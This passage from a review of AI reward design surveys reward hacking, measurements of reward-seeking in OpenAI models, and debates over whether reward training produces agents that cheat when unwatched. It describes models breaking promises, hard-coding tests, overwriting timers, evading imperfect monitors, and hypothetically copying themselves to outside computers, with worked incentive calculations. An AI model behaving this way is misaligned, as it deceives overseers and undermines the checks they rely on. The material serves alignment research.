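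In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead models to adopt those views once the models learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the one between cheating and being a bad character. Developers therefore have to check what a model does after further training, as well as asking it what it thinks of a behaviour.

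Inoculation prompting doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Some of the apparent benefit may come from the difference between training and test prompts. A model can learn to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt, and then look well behaved in a test that leaves it out. In experiments described in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, varying the wording of the inoculation prompt reduced this effect, but the unwanted behaviour then appeared more often in tests. A fair comparison therefore needs test prompts that are equally unfamiliar to all the models.

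### Beliefs about the grader

A model may also do the right thing only because it expects the grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such reward-seeking. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

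Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit is reward hacking, even if it never considers the grader. A reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker acts the same way as a model that follows the developer's intentions. Stating a different grader preference in the prompt doesn't reliably tell them apart, since a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer that looks best. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents.

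Suppose the documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. To rule out these explanations, the researchers train two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the measure as

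grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers its opposite − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

where f is a feature of the output, such as comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the documents merely brought comprehensions to mind, both copies would use them more and the gap would be about zero. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

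The researchers applied this to several copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. On coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set users against developers or a fictional EU law, without a grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. So o3 did not simply become more responsive to any authority it had read about.

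A test of honesty gave a similar result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other it was the reverse. The table gives how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
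|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the documents did not teach it to do this. They changed how much it cut back on breaking promises when it believed honesty would be rewarded. These copies had no safety training, so the figures don't show how the released o3 would behave.

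Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matches Redwood's view that it had learned the hacking less deeply.

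These results suggest that training on exploitable rewards makes models more reward-seeking. The o3 results can't show whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect with flawless rewards, because a large training run is likely to contain some flawed ones. The method also relies on synthetic documents, which had unpredictable effects on later training in experiments by Jose and Stastny. This is less of a concern here because the researchers measured behaviour directly after training on the documents and compared two copies of the model trained on matching sets.

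More varied training worked in CoinRun but may not prevent reward-seeking. Placing the coin at random lowered the return of the agent that ran to the right, but new tasks with a correct grader don't lower the return of a reward-seeker, which does whatever the grader rewards. An imperfect grader even gives the reward-seeker an advantage. Suppose the grader is wrong on 10 of 1,000 tasks, and each task is worth 1 point. A reward-seeker that always predicts the grader correctly earns 1,000 points, while a model that does what the developer intended earns 990. This favours the reward-seeker by about as much as random coin placement favoured the intended goal in CoinRun.

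### Rewarding good traits

Rewards can also have good effects beyond the tasks they cover. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of new data to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning mix. The new data consisted of realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning, but without these conversations.

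The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and mental health. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour outside health, including in tests of deception and reward hacking. When the researchers left out all health and science conversations, the model still did better on health questions. The reward for one subject therefore changed behaviour in others, much as learning to hack on coding problems led to misbehaviour elsewhere.

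After this training, prompts that told the model to play a harmful character had less effect, while prompts that asked for helpful health answers worked as well as before. Later training on bad medical advice also had less effect on a model with this training than on one without it. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

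This evidence can be reconciled with the results on reward-seeking, because Jagadeesh and colleagues changed what the reward favoured, while the o3 run aimed at capabilities. The benchmarks also can't fully distinguish a model that has become more honest from one that has learned that graders like honesty, because both would score well. Resistance to harmful prompts is some evidence that the model has become more honest. Measuring the grader gap with and without the new data would be a more direct test. If the trait training had made the model honest for its own sake, it should keep its promises whatever it believed about the grader.

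### Finding the cause

The table applies to symptoms that appear in repeated runs. Several causes can be present at once, so each comparison should change only one thing.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Comparison that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| The bad behaviour already appears in training and earns a high return | The reward, or a loophole in the environment | Compare its return with that of a corrected run, then close the loophole and retrain with the same reward |
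| The system does well in training but skilfully pursues the wrong thing elsewhere | Training environments that are too alike | Move the real goal away from its usual cues and compare with a policy that ignores it, then retrain with more variety |
| Scores rise, but only for one model family or on old tests | Habits or memorised answers from pretraining | Train the same model with random rewards, and test on newly written problems |
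| Two models respond differently to the same reward | Differences in pretraining | Train both on the same stored answers and rewards |
| Hacking increases although the grader rejects every hack | Reasoning or prompts in the training data | Retrain with the original prompts, or on answers without the reasoning |
| A model that learned one hack misbehaves in unrelated tasks | The way the training prompt framed the hack | Repeat the training with a prompt that permits the hack, and test both models with the same new prompts |
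| The model behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward it | Reward-seeking | Give two copies opposite beliefs about the grader and measure the gap |

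## How much of alignment depends on reward design

Most of the causes in that table lie outside the reward function. Researchers who study the risks of more capable systems still disagree about how much of alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people intend) depends on the reward. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they have different systems in mind.

### A neglected field

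Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learned like a human brain might behave, gives the reward function the largest role. The argument has four steps:

1. The reward function is a tiny part of the code but has a massive influence on what a system ends up doing, as with the flipped sign that trains a chess program to lose.
2. With the wrong reward function, a powerful agent would become callously indifferent to whether people live or die.
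3. Nobody knows what the right reward function is, and few people are looking for it.
4. The human brain also learns from built-in rewards, such as pain and food, and people often turn out compassionate and respectful of norms. Better reward functions therefore probably exist.

Byrnes concludes that researchers should find out how human social instincts work and look for an equivalent in code. Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning, though Byrnes thinks they mostly disagree about how broadly to define the term.

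Byrnes's "starter pack" for reward design collects five ideas. The first is a distinction between *behaviourist* reward functions, which depend only on a system's actions and their results, and those that also depend on what happens inside the system. Almost all reward functions in use are behaviourist. Under such a function, punishing an agent for stealing is the same as punishing it for getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid stealing. Human morality seems to work differently, since people can feel bad about a theft that nobody will ever discover.

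The second idea is that agents often choose plans by predicted reward, which can differ from the reward they would actually receive. Many agents learn a *value function* to make these predictions. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be highly rewarding to the brain. Such a gap could be dangerous in an AI system. If the value function wrongly favours a plan to copy the system to outside computers, the plan may succeed before any reward corrects the error.

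Third, Byrnes wants agents that care about more than the final outcome. An agent that cares only about the outcome could take control away from people and still satisfy the goal that people end up in control by handing it back later. To rule this out, the agent has to judge the plan itself as well as its result. Pride may be a human example, because people enjoy imagining that their friends would approve of what they are doing right now.

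The fourth idea is that the reward should generalise. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes suggests that learned predictors feed into the brain's reward, so knowing a spider is nearby also feels bad. In the same way, people feel sympathy for a friend who is suffering far away.

The last idea is to stop some of the learning early. The more closely an agent's desires match a flawed reward, the more it exploits the flaws. Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion around others, and that the brain pauses this learning when they are alone so they don't unlearn it. Pausing an AI system's learning would reduce reward hacking but could leave the system with poorly formed goals.

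Byrnes offers these as ways of thinking about the problem and has no finished reward function. The first idea, a reward that depends on a system's thoughts, risks training the system to have thoughts that the measurement misses. Similarly, Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Byrnes contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about 30 hours, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Readers' main objections were that the learner driver starts with years of everyday experience and with vision and movement shaped by evolution, and drives on roads that people have redesigned around human abilities for a century. Byrnes answered that reward functions were never meant to explain human ability, and that a fairly simple one could produce an extremely capable agent with bad goals.

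The objection is stronger when applied to motives. People grow up under laws, among others who can retaliate, and with little power over the rest of humanity, so their kindness may depend heavily on their circumstances. Human social instincts are therefore weaker evidence that a reward function could keep a very powerful agent kind.

The other objection is that no single score stays safe when a capable system optimises it hard enough, so alignment also has to rely on pretraining, constraints and tools for inspecting the system. The theorem on omitted quantities supports this, as does the proof by Skalse and colleagues that a simplified reward is almost never safe for every policy. Training may never reach the harmful policies, though, and Byrnes suggests stopping some learning early to keep it from reaching them.

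### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that people misunderstand what reward does. The argument starts from how a policy-gradient update works:

1. The update strengthens whatever the network computed shortly before the reward arrived.
2. Training can therefore strengthen only the motives that are already at work when the system earns reward.
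3. A system that has never thought about reward will have other motives strengthened, such as an interest in reaching the coin or finishing the task.

A system that earned high reward in training does not necessarily have reward as its goal. Turner uses the term *reward optimiser* only for a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without getting reward.

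Suppose a switch in the loading bay adds 10 to the delivery robot's reward without a delivery. A robot that has only earned reward by carrying parcels has no learned tendency to press the switch, just as it had none to take the service lift it never tried. On this view, the designer should ask which motives the reward function is likely to strengthen, rather than treat the function as a description of the goals the system will have.

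One objection is that the argument covers only some algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting it to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a robot that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest reward would press the switch as soon as it predicted the 10 points, even if it had never pressed the switch before.

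It also matters whether the system is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* notes that after training ends, a system only chooses actions, while people keep acquiring new goals as they act.

Language models learn about rewards and graders in pretraining. If a model thinks about its grader during reinforcement learning and then earns a high reward, the update can strengthen that way of thinking. In 2022, Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before a system knew what reward was, but has since withdrawn this argument because of what language models learn in pretraining. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself.

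Turner argues that a model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to do the task, which doesn't show that it cares about the reward signal. Many readers had taken this kind of reward hacking in recent models as proof that Turner was wrong. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But the difference between finding an unintended solution and tampering with the reward is not always clear. One commenter mentions a model that was supposed to make a program faster and instead overwrote the timer, which looks like tampering with the measurement.

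Turner wrote that reply before Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in July 2026. They found that some models act on beliefs about their grader, and that this tendency grew during one large training run. The results don't settle Turner's prediction, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. Turner would concede only if ordinary training produced a model that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal.

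Critics still disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant complains that Claude Opus readily agrees that users dislike its habit of appearing successful, yet keeps doing it. That looks more like an ingrained urge than an attempt to please anyone, as Turner's account would lead us to expect. A researcher who worked on the July measurements replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

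Both descriptions may be right for different models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found that the July result did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

The dispute over what a model values for its own sake matters less to a developer than it might seem. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could hard-code outputs to pass its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice. That reasoning would not stop the model from cheating when it expected to go unnoticed, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

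### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that an agent's reward should come from the measured consequences of its actions, such as exam results, crop yields or energy use, instead of from human judgement. They argue that human judgement holds AI systems back because people who rate an idea before anyone has tried it can't reward a discovery they don't recognise.

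Because no fixed measurement suits every purpose, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to turn measurements into a reward according to what the user wants. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and number of steps. If the user later complains of exhaustion, the network could give more weight to sleep. The agent learns a great deal from the world, while a small amount of human feedback keeps adjusting the reward.

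They present this as a safety advantage. An agent told to produce paperclips would not have to keep making them until it had used up the Earth's resources, because signs of human concern would change its reward first. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set one another when somebody starts gaming them, and acknowledge that the approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes objects that adjusting a reward helps only if at least one of the available settings is safe. If a reward function has 100 adjustable parameters and every setting produces a dangerous agent, no method of choosing a setting will help. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". He expects every setting to be dangerous in a sufficiently powerful agent, because all of them reward outward results. Adding user feedback doesn't change this, since an agent can get positive feedback by threatening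 users as well as by helping them. Feedback may also come too late, after an agent has copied itself elsewhere or changed its reward function.

Silver and Sutton's answer is reasonable for the systems people use today, because developers can correct a faulty reward after seeing its effects. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But this case also counts against Silver and Sutton, because the flattery probably came partly from a reward based on user feedback.

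Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of revising a reward helps show where the disagreement lies. Their guarantee requires frequent reviews and a robot that doesn't interfere with them. A fitness coach that can influence the user only through its advice nearly meets these conditions, although it could still flatter the user. Byrnes has in mind an agent that can deceive the reviewers or prevent the review.

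### The case against optimising reward

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio blames these behaviours on the use of reward itself. He argues that a system trained by trial and error behaves as if rewards were still coming, and that larger models with more training are better at finding actions that achieve their goals. He therefore thinks we should predict what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so he expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow.

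A December paper by Bengio, Metger and Baum develops the argument by analyzing incentives. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers agents that gain reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Such an agent can earn the most reward by treating safety rules as obstacles to get around.

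Suppose completing a task earns 1. Honest work succeeds half the time, while breaking a safety rule always succeeds. The monitor detects 20% of violations and subtracts c for each one it detects. The average rewards are

honest work: 0.5
breaking the rule: 1 − 0.2c

Breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward whenever the penalty c is below 2.5. If further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor, so that the monitor detects only 5% of violations, the penalty must be above 10 to deter them. More training can therefore make the agent less safe even though the reward function stays the same.

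A larger penalty doesn't help if the agent can tell when the monitor is watching. Suppose the monitor watches half of the tasks and catches every violation. An agent that obeys the rule only in those tasks earns 0.5 there and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.75. An agent that always obeys earns 0.5. The first agent never incurs the penalty c, so no value of c changes the result.

The paper makes a similar argument about a model's reasoning before it acts. If a model convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply, breaks the rule and earns a reward, training can strengthen the rationalization along with the action, even when the grader never sees the reasoning. Separate alignment training may not fix this, because a model that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

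In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of this argument. A reward can teach a rule only by penalizing violations, which makes the rule a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it. Drivers treat speed cameras this way, slowing down in front of the camera and speeding up after it. A large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, even when detection is certain, and training penalizes only the violations that somebody notices. In their example, an email agent could close a stalled deal by disclosing a confidential message. The rule should keep the agent from counting the deal as a reason to disclose the message, but a penalty only gives it a reason against disclosure to weigh against the deal.

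Baum and colleagues argue that training on rewarded behaviour still shapes how a model acts on written principles, even when developers use those principles to explain why a rule matters. A model that accepts the principles will act the same way as one that follows them only when doing so is rewarded, wherever a violation would be noticed.

Baum and colleagues draw a conclusion about what training favours. They don't claim that every trained model obeys only when watched, so Turner's account could also be right. A model that practises honesty in thousands of monitored tasks may acquire a habit that persists in unmonitored ones, and OpenAI found that rewards for good traits improved behaviour well beyond the tasks they covered. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a firm constraint could form inside a network, but point out that nothing in the reward selects for it over conditional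 obedience.

### What could replace the reward, and the case for improving it

Bengio's preferred alternative is Scientist AI, which his organisation LawZero is developing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes its core as a predictor that is trained to model the world accurately and never trained to act in it or to please a user. The training data distinguish facts about the world from things people have said, so that the predictor treats a statement of someone's goals as evidence to explain and doesn't adopt those goals.

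*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues formally that a disinterested predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. Training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions, so it has no incentive to influence anyone. Developers could still build an agent around it, in which separate software proposes actions and guardrails block harmful ones. The argument depends on assumptions about training, including that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce. Critics doubt that the approach would work as well in practice and warn that it may arrive too late, because leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

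As a more immediate measure, Baum and colleagues recommend that developers make it impossible for an agent to break rules that no gain should outweigh, for example by denying it access to certain systems, instead of relying on it to choose well. This works only for violations that someone can specify in advance.

Improving the reward may also help. In the numerical example, breaking the rule is attractive partly because an honest agent that can't finish the task earns nothing. If an honest report of failure earned 0.6, honest work would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average. With a 20% chance of detection, any penalty above 1 would then make honest work earn more than breaking the rule, down from 2.5. Baum and colleagues agree that reducing the pressure to finish would make violations rarer, though not impossible.

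Better monitoring can also restrain an agent that obeys only when watched. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) show that even rare audits can deter violations if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which tasks will be audited.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) favours simpler measures of success that are harder to game, and models limited to clearly defined fields such as legal work. This would leave fewer unforeseen ways to earn reward, but developers would lose much of the generality they want.

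Relying on instruction without changing the reward seems less promising. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers showed a model examples of honest persuasion and then rewarded it only for persuading. It soon returned to prohibited tactics, although its reasoning indicated that it could identify them as prohibited.

Recent models give some reason for optimism. In the coding test of *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), several of the newest Claude and GPT versions never cheated, while most earlier versions cheated in more than half of their attempts. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a single sentence about which instruction took priority eliminated cheating. Baum and colleagues would reply that these models may have recognised that they were being tested. That is possible but can't be assumed,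 and the same objection could be made to any good result. These tests show that cheating on visible tasks is not inevitable, but they don't show what the models do when they believe nobody is checking.

### Different systems and different predictions

Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. Byrnes mainly discusses future agents that learn like brains and get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, and considers them much harder to align than today's language models. A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits and ideas from human text, so its behavior depends less on the reward. But as developers add more reinforcement learning, arguments about reward-trained agents become more relevant to language models.

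| Position | Main kind of system | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Brain-like agents | Rewards based only on outward behaviour eventually produce agents that scheme | A very capable agent with such a reward that stays honest when it could safely cheat |
| Turner | Policy-gradient systems, including language models | Ordinary training produces attachment to tasks and habits more than to the reward signal | A model that reliably gives up its task to influence its reward |
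| Silver and Sutton | Long-lived agents that learn from the world | User feedback corrects most faulty rewards in time | Agents that learn to manipulate feedback faster than people can correct them |
| Bengio, and Baum and colleagues | Language-model agents | Training against an imperfect monitor favours obeying only when watched | Violations that fall just as fast in tasks the agent believes nobody is watching |

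Byrnes and Bengio agree that a penalty on outward behaviour teaches an agent not to get caught. They disagree about the remedy, and the right one depends on whether a reward can detect a system's intentions while training pushes the system to hide them. Google's accident is discouraging, but it involved written reasoning, which a model can easily change without changing what it does. Activity measured inside the network might be harder to disguise.

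Turner and Bengio disagree about whether one can reasonably predict a trained system's behaviour by asking what would earn the most reward. Researchers can test part of this by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If behaviour changes with the belief, Bengio's method works for that model, whatever the model ultimately values. If it doesn't, a developer will learn more from examining which habits training strengthened.
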